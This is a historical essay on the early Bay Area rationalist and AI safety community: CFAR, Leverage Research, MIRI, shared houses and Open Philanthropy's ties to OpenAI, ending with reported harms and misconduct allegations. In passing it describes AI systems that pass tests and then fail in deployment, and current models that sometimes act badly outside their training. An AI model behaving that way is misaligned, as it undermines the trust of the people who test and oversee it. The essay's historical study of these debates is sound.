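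Some people still valued CFAR because it taught general skills without telling them which cause to support. In December 2016 Salamon wrote two LessWrong posts about CFAR's new focus on AI safety, the second about what people had wanted from "cause neutrality". Galef stepped down as president around the same time and Salamon replaced her. Galef started a project to improve discussion between effective altruists and people in technology and universities, and Salamon said it would "not have opinions on AI".

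Salamon thought the argument about the danger from AI was sound, so she could reasonably believe that teaching people to reason would help them see that danger. But this belief made it harder to tell whether the teaching worked. If participants became worried about AI, the staff could take this as a sign of clearer thinking, when the participants might only have been swayed by spending four days with likeable people who were worried about it. A fair test would have to measure reasoning on subjects where the teachers had no preferred answer.

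### Leverage Research

People at Leverage Research lived and worked together for years, whereas CFAR's participants usually went home after a few days. Geoff Anders, who had trained as a philosopher, founded Leverage in 2011 and based much of its early work on Connection Theory, his own psychological theory.

According to the theory, people want a small number of things for their own sake and do everything else as a means to them. In this view, people also keep whatever beliefs let them expect to get all of those things. Someone who wants to be admired, for instance, may go on believing in a hopeless business because giving up that belief would mean giving up hope of admiration. Arguing about the business's finances would not help much until the person saw another way to be admired. Leverage's staff interviewed people at length and drew charts linking their beliefs and habits to these basic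 wants.

Anders hoped that a better understanding of the mind would make his staff much more capable, so that they could take on the world's largest problems. His Connection Theory somewhat resembled goal factoring, which only requires that people sometimes have several reasons for what they do, but he meant it to explain human action in general. He had developed it mostly from introspection and interviews, and academic psychologists did not take it up.

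The staff tested these ideas on themselves and one another. Most of them lived together, so a colleague trying to change someone's beliefs might also be a housemate. Former members later described serious harm. At the time, outsiders knew Leverage better for hosting effective altruism summits. After the 2013 summit, it ran a larger one in 2014. These were the movement's first regular gatherings in the Bay Area, and the EA Global conferences replaced them in 2015.

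### Why so many people shared houses

High rent was the simplest reason to share a house. *Better Living Through Group Chemistry* (Ruiz and You, 2024), a study of San Francisco's shared houses, explains that the region had very high rents and many large old houses, whose bedrooms and common rooms suited groups. One notice preserved by LessWrong offered a three-bedroom, one-bathroom house in Berkeley for $4,100 a month, or nearly $1,370 a room. Rationalists already lived in several other houses on the street, and the writer wanted more of them to live close together so that it would "feel like more of a community".

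People also moved to the Bay Area because the organisations were there. The Singularity Institute and GiveWell were already based there when 80,000 Hours announced in May 2016 that it was moving from Oxford. It finished the move by October, though it returned to Britain in 2019. A young person arriving for a job or a workshop often knew nobody there outside the community. Sharing a house with other members was cheaper than living alone and gave the newcomer friends.

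Residents hosted dinners, parties and talks, and let visitors sleep on their sofas. A visitor who was looking for work might meet a future colleague there. By 2017 there were enough rationalist houses to hold a competition between them, the Rationalist House Games, which CFAR apparently ran. People in this circle also formed romantic relationships with each other, so a separation could disrupt someone's home, friendships and job at once.

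Some people were unhappy after moving to Berkeley, and from about 2016 members argued over whether so many should go there. One writer quoted by LessWrong saw enthusiastic people leave for Berkeley, "go quiet on social media" and seem changed six months later. Another left the Bay Area's winter solstice gathering, an annual rationalist celebration, thinking that people had moved for a community that did not exist. To this writer, newcomers seemed to be competing to spend time with "a tiny number of well-connected people", and everyone seemed lonely.

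Others thought moving to the Bay Area was well worth it. One called it among the best things a person could do about existential risk, because hundreds of like-minded people lived there and could start projects together. Both descriptions may be accurate, since a newcomer who quickly found a job or a good house would meet people through it, but someone without either could live a few streets away and remain outside the community.

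### The house Karnofsky shared with the Amodeis

In his September 2016 account of how he had changed his mind, Karnofsky mentioned that he lived with Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who wrote about the far future. Beckstead had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and was by then at Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky described their other housemates, whom he did not name, as mostly sympathetic to effective altruism but not deeply involved in it.

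The following March, Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) named two more residents, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers and advisers to Open Philanthropy. It disclosed that they "live in the same house as Holden" and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Fortune (2025) reported that the engaged couple had lived with Dario.

Keach Hagey and Berber Jin reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2026 (republished by To Vima) that Karnofsky and both Amodeis were living in a San Francisco group house by early 2016. Dario was then an AI researcher at Google, and Daniela worked at Stripe, an online payments company. These accounts are compatible but do not show exactly when each person moved in or out. Beckstead's presence is certain only for 2016 and Christiano's only for 2017.

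Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, often visited. He had worked with Daniela at Stripe, and he became interested in some effective altruist ideas through Karnofsky. One day in early 2016, Brockman, Karnofsky and Dario Amodei argued at the house about how to build AI. Brockman thought that if AI was going to change everyone's life, its makers should tell all 300 million Americans. Karnofsky and Amodei were reluctant to broadcast the most dramatic predictions, and Amodei thought it would be better to tell the government first. Brockman concluded that the other two did not want the public to know what was happening.

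Hagey and Jin reconstructed this conversation ten years later from interviews with people close to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had by then become bitter rivals. Karnofsky's writing that spring supports only part of Brockman's interpretation, because he seems to have wanted careful public discussion rather than secrecy. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), he worried that exaggerated media coverage would lead to premature regulation and turn AI researchers against the subject. But Karnofsky (2016) also published his own predictions in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, where he gave at least a 10 per cent chance that within twenty years AI would change the world as much as the industrial revolution had.

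It is harder to judge how much sharing a house affected Karnofsky's opinions. He wrote in 2016 that his changing social circle had been a factor, "though a relatively minor one". He said he saw few people from the community outside work but had learned about some of its views through Beckstead. People cannot easily measure such an influence on themselves, and housemates can persuade each other gradually over years.

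His friendships also affected what he could learn. The technical advisers he consulted most on when powerful AI might arrive were Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, whom he called "close friends I've met through GiveWell and effective altruism". They let him listen to detailed discussions of the technology that he could not hear elsewhere. He admitted that all three were early in their careers and did not represent researchers in general, and that he risked relying on them too heavily. He also saw a danger of an "echo chamber", in which his advisers and the effective altruists reinforced what he already believed.

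As a precaution, Karnofsky and his colleagues asked to talk to 35 AI researchers they did not know well in the spring of 2016, making a particular effort to find sceptics. They had spoken to 25 by the time he published his essay, and had met fewer strong sceptics than they expected. But a few well-known researchers who they thought might be very sceptical declined to talk, so the conversations probably made the field look friendlier to his view than it was.

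### How acquaintances became colleagues

Daniela Amodei told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that she joined Stripe when it had about 40 employees. Brockman was her boss there for a time. In *Building Anthropic*, a conversation among founders of the AI company Anthropic, she recalled that when Brockman was starting OpenAI, she introduced him to her brother and said, "The smartest person that I know is Dario." Brockman tried to recruit Dario and another member of the household for the founding team in 2015, but neither joined then. Dario accepted in mid-2016, impressed by the researchers OpenAI had attracted, and Brockman later recruited Daniela.

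This connection depended on a workplace and a family more than on effective altruism, but the movement mattered much more in bringing Karnofsky onto OpenAI's board. Amodei had supported GiveWell since its early years and had helped Karnofsky assess the case for the Singularity Institute in 2011. In 2013 Amodei and Steinhardt went with Karnofsky to a meeting about MIRI's strategy, according to an earlier review of the subject by Coefficient Giving. By 2016 Amodei was one of Karnofsky's main advisers on AI, and he then joined OpenAI. In March 2017 Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of a $30 million grant from Open Philanthropy. The grant page listed "informal relationships" between the two staffs as one reason to expect them to communicate well.

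Olah met Amodei and the physicist Jared Kaplan when he first visited the Bay Area at nineteen. He and Amodei later sat at neighbouring desks at Google, where they decided to write down some practical problems in AI safety. Olah talked to about 20 Google researchers to build support for the paper. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out in June 2016, with Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and Christiano among its six authors. Within days, Karnofsky added a link to it in his essay for readers who wanted to know more about the technical work he hoped to fund.

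Open Philanthropy also hired from the organisations it was studying. Daniel Dewey, who worked on its AI plans, had been at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute, and a research associate at MIRI. Luke Muehlhauser had answered Karnofsky's criticisms on MIRI's behalf in 2012. By 2016 he was at Open Philanthropy, reviewing the evidence about when advanced AI would arrive. Karnofsky relied on this review, in which Muehlhauser found serious faults in the existing surveys of experts.

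A funder that wanted experienced staff had to make appointments like these, because very few people had studied AI risk for years. But those few had mostly thought the subject important enough to work on when hardly anyone else did. Someone who had examined the argument in 2008 and found it weak would probably have moved on, and would not have been available to advise anybody in 2016.

### What was unusual by Silicon Valley's standards

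Young people in San Francisco's technology industry also lived together, hired their friends and talked about work at home. Ruiz and You described how founders, many of them just out of university, moved to the city in large numbers in the 2010s. In 2016 residents of a house called Mission Control, aged 18 to 23, paid between $950 and $1,450 a month and slept on mattresses on the floor. Some houses let a newcomer stay for a few months before the residents voted on whether they could remain. Their organisers believed that meeting the right person could change someone's life and that there was little harm in meeting the wrong one.

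AI safety differed from the start-up world mainly in how people learned whether they were right. Start-up founders may flatter one another, but they eventually find out whether customers will buy the product. MIRI and CFAR had no comparable test, since nobody could observe whether they had made a future catastrophe less likely. They depended on donors and on the judgement of other people in the field, who were often their friends, so a mistaken belief that everyone shared could last much longer than a bad product.

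An investor who backs a housemate's company loses his own or his clients' money if the company fails. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, gave away Moskovitz and Tuna's money and expected no financial return, so a grant could fail without anyone noticing. But it published the reasons for its grants and stated who lived with whom, which private investors rarely do. Those disclosures are largely why outsiders know about the household in such detail.

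### Who was left out

In LessWrong's reader surveys from these years, roughly nine in ten respondents were men, and most were white and in their twenties. The surveys covered readers worldwide, so they are an imperfect guide to who lived in the Bay Area houses. But CFAR and MIRI found many of their participants and staff through the blog, whose readers were a very narrow demographic group.

These arrangements further narrowed the range of people who could easily take part. Crowded shared houses suited young single people better than parents. People from abroad generally needed a visa to work in the United States, and a $3,900 workshop was a large expense for a student without financial help. Someone with a mortgage in another city had much more to lose by moving than a recent graduate did.

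San Francisco's poorer residents lived nearby but had no part in these discussions. *Empire of AI* (2025) describes how free dinners and paid rides home let people in the technology industry move through the city without seeing how others lived. It contrasts Sam Altman's confidence that people could create and manage beneficial general AI with his view that San Francisco's housing crisis was too hard to solve.

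The debate also became harder to follow from outside the Bay Area. One LessWrong reader complained that in-person discussion, for example at CFAR workshops, had "far outstripped" what people had published on the blogs. In 2009 a reader in Sweden or Australia could follow most of the debate from home. A few years later, people in Berkeley could tell a critic that their thinking had moved on, and the critic had no easy way to check whether it had improved.

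## 2010 to 2014: the belief that only a few people understood the danger

People in Berkeley relied on one another's judgement partly because they believed hardly anyone else was dealing with the danger from AI. In the October 2013 conversation about MIRI's plans that Open Philanthropy later published, Yudkowsky said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem and that he did not expect this to change. He said MIRI's mission was therefore to "just go do it". It is easy to show that very few people were working on AI risk at the time, but harder to show that very few understood it.

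### How small the field was

AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) added up the budgets of organisations that were explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. These organisations spent $1.75 million in 2014, and MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute accounted for almost all of it. The total was less than Peter Thiel's first investment in DeepMind. Spending rose to about $3.3 million in 2015 and perhaps $6.6 million in 2016, when more than 50 organisations had some kind of programme. No similar total exists for the years before 2014, but the Singularity Institute was spending about $500,000 a year in early 2011.

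Even at the end of 2016, MIRI had the largest group of technical safety researchers, with seven research fellows. Google DeepMind probably had the equivalent of three or four people working full time on safety, most of whom had just arrived. OpenAI and Google Brain, another Google research group, had one or two. That makes roughly a dozen people, not counting academics on short grants.

These figures are rough. AI Impacts estimated the companies' spending by guessing how much time each researcher gave to safety and pricing a full year at $300,000. A researcher who left a poorly funded nonprofit for OpenAI could therefore count for about ten times as much spending while doing no more work. The count also left out computer scientists who studied how to verify or control software for other reasons. If some of their work turns out to help with advanced AI, more people were working on the problem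 than they or MIRI realised.

### Who else had raised the subject

I. J. Good saw the difficulty as soon as he described the intelligence explosion in 1965. According to Timelines, he wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In 1970 he hoped people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had published a warning about automation in 1960, and the American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner discussed the risk from general AI at some length in a 2004 book on catastrophes. MIRI later judged that Posner had apparently reached his conclusions independently of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. MIRI took one of its main arguments from Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper on the drives of advanced AI.

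Some of the best-qualified computer scientists had also considered the danger and thought it remote. In 2008 and 2009 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel of leading computer scientists to consider AI's long-term future. They were mostly sceptical that there would be an intelligence explosion or that people would lose control of intelligent machines on a large scale, but they recommended more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems.

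Other researchers took the danger more seriously when asked. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on one of Scott Alexander's blogs, describes a survey that Bostrom and his colleague Vincent Müller sent between 2012 and 2014 to 550 people with some claim to expertise in AI. Respondents in ordinary technical research put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe at around 7 per cent, while those in more speculative fields, such as the philosophy of AI, put it at around 20 per cent. People who answer such surveys may be unusually interested in the subject, but 7 per cent is a very high probability for a disaster that almost nobody was working to prevent.

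The community was right that almost no one else was working on the problem, but many other people knew about it. Most of them either doubted it or thought it was too early to act, as Karnofsky did in 2011.

### What LessWrong's readers feared most

Even among LessWrong's readers, most did not think AI was the most likely disaster. Volunteers surveyed them in 2009 and then nearly every year from 2011. The 2009 survey, reported in *Survey Results*, had only 166 respondents. Of these, 114 had an opinion on the debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson about how suddenly AI would improve, and three quarters of those 114 sided with Yudkowsky.

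Later surveys asked which disaster was most likely, usually worded as which was most likely to kill more than 90 per cent of humanity before 2100, as in *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis*. An engineered pandemic came top in every survey.

| Survey | Respondents | Chose an engineered pandemic | Chose AI | AI's place in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1,090 | 17.8% | 16.5% | 2nd |
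| 2012 | 1,195 | 23.0% | 13.5% | 3rd |
| 2013 | 1,636 | 22.8% | 14.2% | 3rd |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 20.6% | 16.2% | 2nd |
| 2016 | 3,083 | 22.5% | 17.2% | 3rd |

The number of respondents nearly tripled, according to the figures in *This LessWrong Survey had the lowest turnout since Scott's original survey*, but the share who chose AI stayed at about one in six. The share rose slightly in 2016 only because that year's percentages leave out people who skipped the question. Calculated the same way, the 2014 share would have been 17.6 per cent.

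The question may have understated readers' concern about AI as an existential risk. A plague that killed 90 per cent of the seven billion people then alive would not necessarily meet Bostrom's definition, because the 700 million survivors might rebuild. In an informal poll at an Oxford conference on global catastrophes in July 2008, whether AI or a pandemic ranked higher depended on the number of deaths. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported median estimates of a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pandemic would kill at least a billion people by 2100 and a 2 per cent chance that one would kill everyone. For superintelligent AI, both figures were 5 per cent. The participants apparently thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone. A LessWrong reader who agreed with them could sensibly name a pandemic in the site's survey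 and still work on AI.

More committed readers were also more worried about AI. In the comments on *2011 Survey Results*, a user analysed 822 of the responses, measuring each person's ties to the community by how long they had been in it, how much of the Sequences they had read, and how many points other users had given their comments. People with stronger ties were more likely to choose AI, expected the Singularity sooner and gave humanity a lower chance of reaching 2100 without a catastrophe. Reading the Sequences may have persuaded them, or readers who weren't persuaded may have left. The data come from a single survey, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

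Many readers agreed about the danger without doing much about it. In *2014 Survey Results*, readers rated their agreement with MIRI's mission at 3.9 out of 5 on average, and its effectiveness at 3.2. At least three quarters of those who reported their donations had given nothing to MIRI or CFAR that year. Therefore, only a small minority of readers felt that humanity's survival depended on them. The surveys did not report Bay Area readers separately.

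### Why one more person seemed to matter so much

Effective altruists use "neglectedness" to mean how few people and how little money already go to a problem. They expect one more person to achieve more on a neglected problem than on a crowded one, because the first people to work on any problem take the most promising projects.

People often make this precise by assuming logarithmic returns, where each doubling of the workforce produces the same amount of further progress. If N equally able people produce progress worth k × ln N, where k is a constant, then one more person adds about k/N. Someone who joins a group of ten therefore adds about a thousand times as much as someone who joins a group of ten thousand (953 times by the exact formula). Someone who believed this and knew that only a dozen people were working on AI safety could conclude that no other career would do nearly as much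 good.

By the same formula, the value of an extra dollar should have fallen by nearly three quarters as the field's spending rose from $1.75 million to $6.6 million between 2014 and 2016. *Room For More Funding In AI Safety Is Highly Uncertain* estimated that the main organisations and projects could have used $10 million to $25 million productively in 2016, which suggests that there was still plenty of useful work to pay for. However, the paper also criticised such estimates for varying far too much.

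The calculation depends on several assumptions that people could easily forget once they had the answer. It treats k as the same for both problems. If a doubling of effort achieves a thousandth as much on AI safety as on malaria, the advantage of the smaller field disappears. When Karnofsky compared AI safety work in 2011 to designing Facebook before the internet existed, he was in effect claiming that k was tiny for AI safety at the time. A problem may also have few people working on it because others have looked at it and correctly decided that they could not help.

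Logarithmic returns also imply steady progress from the beginning, but some projects are worth nothing until they are nearly finished. If a bridge takes a hundred builders, the eleventh achieves nothing unless another eighty-nine follow. Yudkowsky described the alignment problem in much this way. He thought an AI with almost the right values might be no more useful than a phone number with one wrong digit. On his view, the value of one more researcher was the chance that they would make the difference between success and failure. That chance could be large if the field was close to a solution, but close to zero if a dozen people were attempting the work of thousands. MIRI's supporters could not safely combine his account with a formula in which every small step adds value.

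It is also unclear whom to count in N. *Safety Research & Resources*, a compilation of estimates, gives figures of about 400 full-time researchers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. If someone in 2012 was doing work that these people would later have done anyway, with real systems to test, the early start was worth much less than 1/N. It was worth more if the early researchers' example drew the later ones in. The formula accounts for neither possibility, and it assumes that all researchers are equally able, which MIRI did not believe.

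### Taking responsibility

Yudkowsky had described this sense of duty in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. His Harry tells Hermione about "heroic responsibility", the idea that someone who reports a problem to a teacher is still to blame if the teacher fails to solve it. Applied to AI, this meant that nobody could leave the problem to governments, universities or companies just because it was officially their job. Some people found the idea inspiring, and others later said it had harmed them.

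Luke Muehlhauser was less absolute. In the 2013 conversation, he said he was moving MIRI towards technical research partly because "no one else will" do it. But he also expected that trying to design a safe AI would teach MIRI things about strategy that nobody could learn "from a philosopher's chair". He thought that technical work attracted cleverer people and that universities took it more seriously. He also said MIRI could now specialise because groups such as CFAR and the Future of Humanity Institute had taken over other tasks.

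If there were few suitable people, it made sense for them to live near one another, which was one of the arguments for moving to Berkeley. It also made sense to treat recruiting as urgent, because MIRI thought that only a handful of mathematicians anywhere might be able to help and that most of them had never heard of the problem.

Persuading other AI researchers to be careful seemed much less useful. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* compared the teams trying to build general AI to a pack of cards in which the ace of spades destroys the world. Persuading one team to stop only discards a card, which gains a little time before the next team takes its turn. "You keep dealing through the deck until you turn up the ace of spades," the contributor wrote, unless another team solves the harder problem of safe AI in time.

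This reasoning suggested that somebody trustworthy should build the AI. The Singularity Institute had originally meant to do this itself, as its first declared aim shows. By 2013 the plan was vaguer, and one of Karnofsky's main questions at the meeting was whether MIRI should focus mainly on building its own AI or on producing research for everybody. Yudkowsky had said earlier in the meeting that the work did not necessarily have to happen "in MIRI's basement". But he had little hope of approaching some unknown project thirty years later, just before it destroyed the world, and handing over results that would make its AI safe. He expected success only from a project that had been far more concerned from the start than any AI project was then.

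Whether so few people could help therefore depended partly on a technical question, and Karnofsky's two advisers at the meeting disagreed with Yudkowsky about it. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, doubted that safety had to be part of a system from the beginning. He thought that the more technical safety work researchers did, the later in development someone could apply it. He also doubted that mathematicians were necessarily the right people for the work. Dario Amodei did not see why an AI would have to be dangerous because it contained a part that nobody fully understood, such as an image-recognition system of the kind Google might build within ten or twenty years.

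Yudkowsky was basically content for an AI system to use statistical learning in a part that only recognised images. He worried about the parts that chose the system's actions, and above all about any parts that could rewrite its program, where one error might permanently change its goals. He argued that testing would not be enough, because a system can pass ten thousand trials in simulation and then fail in the real world, where conditions are different. Steinhardt replied that a system which broke down so easily would usually not work well to begin with.

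Steinhardt's view implied that thousands of ordinary AI engineers could contribute to safety and that MIRI's main task was to interest them in it, while Yudkowsky's implied that most of them were working on designs nobody could make safe. AI companies have since taken Steinhardt's side in practice, by training large systems first and then trying to correct their behaviour. Their models have become useful and often well behaved, but they still sometimes act badly in situations their training did not cover, which was Yudkowsky's worry.

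### Keeping quiet

The same beliefs made the institute cautious about publishing. From 2005 to 2007 Yudkowsky worked at various times with three other researchers on how an AI might reason about itself and make decisions. They published almost none of this work, partly because they did not want to help anyone build general AI before they knew how to make it safe. In 2011 the staff gave Karnofsky a similar reason for not selling or patenting their ideas. According to Timelines, MIRI announced near the end of 2018 that it would keep its research private by default.

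Publishing carried some risk, since a result that helps a careful team can also help a careless one. But MIRI had published little that persuaded other researchers it knew anything worth hiding. Secrecy also kept experts from finding mistakes in its work and made its record nearly impossible to judge, because a donor could not tell a group with dangerous discoveries from a group with none. MIRI did not keep all its work secret, however. It also published papers and ran workshops for outside mathematicians.

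People who complained that nobody else understood the danger were also wary of telling too many people about it, partly because they feared bad publicity. Even in early 2017, AI Impacts found that little work went into explaining AI safety to outsiders, largely because organisations were afraid of framing the subject badly.

### Whether the community was too closed

LessWrong's members had heard about the risks of becoming a cult from Yudkowsky himself. In several posts of 2007, he argued that any group with a cause tends to drift towards cultish behaviour unless its members keep resisting, and that a good cause gives no protection. He also described the "evaporative cooling of group beliefs". When a group's beliefs run into trouble, the most sceptical members leave first and the rest are more fervent on average, just as a liquid cools when its fastest molecules escape.

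Suppose, for example, that five members of a group put the chance of disaster from AI at 10 per cent and five put it at 50 per cent. The average is 30 per cent. If four of the sceptics leave, the average rises to about 43 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind. The remaining sceptic is also outnumbered five to one.

Readers were still worrying about this in 2012. In April they discussed how to attract more and better contrarians, and in June they debated the site's intellectual insularity. One respondent to that year's survey, asked to describe LessWrong in a sentence, called it a "Robot god apocalypse cult spinoff from Harry Potter", and the organisers published the remark with the results.

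The surveys offer some evidence both for and against the idea that readers deferred to Yudkowsky. Five out of six named a different disaster from the one he feared most. But in *2014 Survey Results*, people who agreed with MIRI's mission were also somewhat more likely to accept the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics (a correlation of 0.26) and to expect cryonics, the freezing of the dead for later revival, to succeed (0.22). Yudkowsky had argued for both in his posts, and neither has much to do with whether AI is dangerous. This suggests that some readers were trusting him across several subjects instead of judging each argument separately.

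The surveys also tested whether readers' confidence matched their accuracy. In 2011 readers guessed when Newton published his *Principia*. They were slightly underconfident, with an average confidence of 34 per cent, while 42 per cent of them were close enough. In 2012 they guessed when the statistician Thomas Bayes was born, and those who felt about 50 per cent sure were right only 17 per cent of the time. Long-standing members did no better than newcomers. A single question is a poor test, because one common misconception can mislead everyone at once, but the results gave the community no reason to think its reasoning was reliably better than other people's.

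Public criticism became harder to find as LessWrong declined. According to the EA Forum, Yudkowsky turned mainly to fiction around 2013 and Alexander moved most of his writing to his own blog, Slate Star Codex. By 2015 LessWrong had a fraction of its former activity. In 2012 Karnofsky had been able to post his objections where almost everyone involved would read and answer them, but three years later critics had no equally good place to post. Much of the discussion took place in private among people who already agreed on the main points.

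In *EA Safety* (2026), Venkatesh Rao, a blogger who has known many rationalists for nearly twenty years, thinks that they are good at stating uncertainty within a theory but bad at doubting the theory itself. In his view, they may argue over whether a probability is 60 or 80 per cent without asking what counts as valuable, which futures matter or who is entitled to set priorities. He is writing about the movement of 2026, which is much larger and more powerful. His criticism only partly fits the early years, since Hanson, Karnofsky and Steinhardt all attacked basic assumptions about AI and received long replies. It better fits the community's ethical premises, such as the enormous value of future lives, which members less often debated with people who rejected their whole approach to ethics.

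Accused of ignoring the experts, supporters reasonably replied that most experts who dismissed the danger had not responded to the actual arguments, and that many seemed to think the worry was about robots becoming resentful, as in films. If so, their disagreement was weak evidence against the danger. But busy scientists ignore most unusual theories without refuting them, and most of those theories are wrong. The institute also tended to publish on blogs, which made its arguments easy to miss.

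In the Slate Star Codex post *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, Alexander answered the critics differently. He objected that journalists kept quoting the same few sceptics, such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, and he listed eminent AI researchers who had taken the risk seriously. Some leaders of the field, he wrote, had helped to raise the subject "from the very beginning". This was a better defence of the argument about AI than saying that the experts had not studied it. But it also meant that people outside Berkeley had always understood the danger too, and that those in Berkeley could have looked elsewhere for more colleagues and critics.

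## Harm reported by people who were there, and the replies

The community had few critics nearby, and its members had few outsiders to turn to when something went wrong. Several people who had lived or worked there later said publicly that it had harmed them. Most of what they described happened between 2015 and 2019, at the end of the early period or just after it, but in organisations and friendships that had formed earlier. The accounts range from bad jobs to killings, and outsiders have checked some far more thoroughly than others.

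### Leverage Research

Leverage in its original form broke up in 2019. Two years later, while Geoff Anders was seeking money for a smaller successor, the pseudonymous LessWrong post *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* (2021) set out basic facts about the old organisation that people close to it already knew but nobody had published in one place. The writer, who had friends who had been involved, denied wanting to discredit them.

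Zoe Curzi, who worked at Leverage Research from 2017 to 2019, published a much more personal account in October 2021, which readers discussed on LessWrong under the title *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research*. Curzi wrote that a small group of young people was supposed to save the world by using Anders's psychology to become as capable as Elon Musk, and that many of them seriously expected to take over the US government. Their main technique was "debugging", in which one person helped another find and change the beliefs behind a problem. Her own group eventually held sessions of up to six hours to get rid of "demons" that they believed a rival group had put into their minds. She said she had symptoms of trauma after she left.

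Brennan (2025), in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, an article for the magazine Asterisk, described how people at Leverage came to take the demons literally after starting with them as a metaphor. Leverage's researchers noticed that Connection Theory, Anders's account of how people's beliefs serve their goals, did not explain everything about the mind, so they tried other approaches, including bodywork. They began to think that mental habits could pass from one person to another through tiny facial expressions and other unconscious signals, and they called these habits demons. Over time many of them decided that the occult was a real way to influence the unconscious, and even deciding whose turn it was to get groceries could mean working around a colleague's belief in magic.

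Ozy Brennan, a rationalist, interviewed ten people associated with Leverage and similar groups, and the interviews support the strangest part of Curzi's account. They are not fully independent evidence, since by 2025 anyone who had been at Leverage had probably read her essay. The interviewees also said that experiences varied widely. Leverage consisted of many small research groups, and some remained quite ordinary to the end. In the worst groups, trainers who put others through exhausting sessions were having panic attacks themselves. The interviewees did not blame any single person.

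Anders apologised in an open letter soon after Curzi's essay appeared. Leverage then held its own inquiry into former members' bad experiences and published a report in 2022. The inquiry could not establish how many people Leverage had harmed, because people harmed by an organisation are unlikely to trust its investigation of itself. Leverage's former head of operations, writing under the name Cathleen, published a long and more sympathetic account in December 2021.

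According to LessWrong's *About Leverage Research*, most people now agree that Leverage harmed at least some members. They still disagree about whether it was a cult or a group of adults who knowingly took risks to attempt something difficult. Consent is hard to judge because people who agreed to an experimental technique in 2015 could not have foreseen what it would become by 2018. The successor organisation has a narrower purpose, keeps work separate from its staff's personal lives and tells the public much more about what it does. Leverage Research now says its mission is to study and support "responsible scientific advance".

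### MIRI and CFAR

Some rationalists replied to Curzi's essay that their own, better-established organisations had good safeguards against this kind of harm. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, disagreed. A few days after Curzi's essay, she published *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021), in which she explained that she had said little in public until then, largely because she was afraid.

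Taylor had suffered a psychotic episode in late 2017. She described colleagues who thought AI might soon kill everyone, and enough secrecy that researchers found it hard to discuss their work even with one another. She had come to fear that her own ideas might help cause a disaster. She compared her experience with Curzi's but did not present MIRI and CFAR as unusually bad employers, because she thought many ordinary workplaces harmed people too.

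Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, replied that he believed she was truthfully reporting what she remembered. He said he was reluctant to criticise her account because people might not dare to complain if their former employer publicly disputed what they said. But he endorsed another commenter's recollections, which he said more or less matched his own.

An anonymous commenter wrote that CFAR staff had come to feel cut off from the rest of society, spent most of their time together and looked down on outsiders as "normies". A former CFAR employee replied that this matched their experience "zero percent", and that they had grown closer to friends and family outside the community while working there. The two may have worked there at different times or moved in different circles.

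Several commenters thought Leverage had been much worse than MIRI or CFAR. One guessed that a random American would be at least ten times more horrified by watching a member of Leverage's psychology team in 2018 or 2019 than by watching a random employee of MIRI or CFAR. Another, who had worked at both MIRI and CFAR and had not much enjoyed either, was also confident that Leverage had done wider and more serious harm. This person said that MIRI and CFAR staff were trying to establish the facts in the comments, while Leverage's staff had mostly defended their reputation in similar discussions. These commenters were inside the community, but the second had little reason to flatter a former employer.

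Scott Alexander wrote the reply that most changed readers' minds. He said Taylor had left out the influence of Michael Vassar, the Singularity Institute's former president. Alexander alleged that Vassar had made several people connected with MIRI and CFAR paranoid about those organisations and had encouraged them to take drugs. Vassar disputed this, and Alexander later added a note to his comment saying so.

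By the time Taylor replied in *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), readers' votes had lowered her first post's score from above 200 to 61, while Alexander's comment stood at 382. Yudkowsky and others thought her omission was serious enough to be misleading. In her reply, Taylor rejected Alexander's explanation and described frightening thought experiments connected with her work at MIRI.

The votes show whom readers found more convincing, but they can't establish what caused one person's illness. A stressful job, frightening ideas, drugs and suspicious friends could all have contributed, and no one can test what would have happened in 2017 without one of them. Commenters also spread mistakes. One repeated a rumour about the private life of someone else who had been ill, and that person had to dig out an old account to correct it.

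### Allegations of sexual misconduct

In February 2023 Charlotte Alter reported in Time that seven women connected with effective altruism had described misconduct ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. Many of the women she interviewed asked her not to name them. Some blamed the overlap of work, friendship and dating, which meant that a man who made an advance might also have influence over a woman's career. The following month Ellen Huet reported further allegations in a Bloomberg Businessweek article about the Bay Area's AI scene. She wrote that some women who had complained to the police or to community mediators felt that others then treated them as troublemakers.

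Most of these allegations have never gone to court, and readers cannot check the anonymous ones. But reporters usually know who their anonymous sources are and can ask to see messages or speak to friends the women told at the time, so anonymous allegations made to reporters carry more weight than unsigned forum posts.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, an Oxford researcher, said publicly that he was the man Time had described making inappropriate sexual remarks to a woman who was staying at his home around the time of a job interview. He apologised and resigned from the board of Effective Ventures UK, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. An employee who handled complaints for the Centre had known about the incident since 2021, and she apologised for how she had dealt with it. The board hired an outside law firm to investigate his conduct and the handling of the complaint. The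 incident took place in Britain, so it is weak evidence about Bay Area houses, but it shows that a complaint could stay within a small group of colleagues for years.

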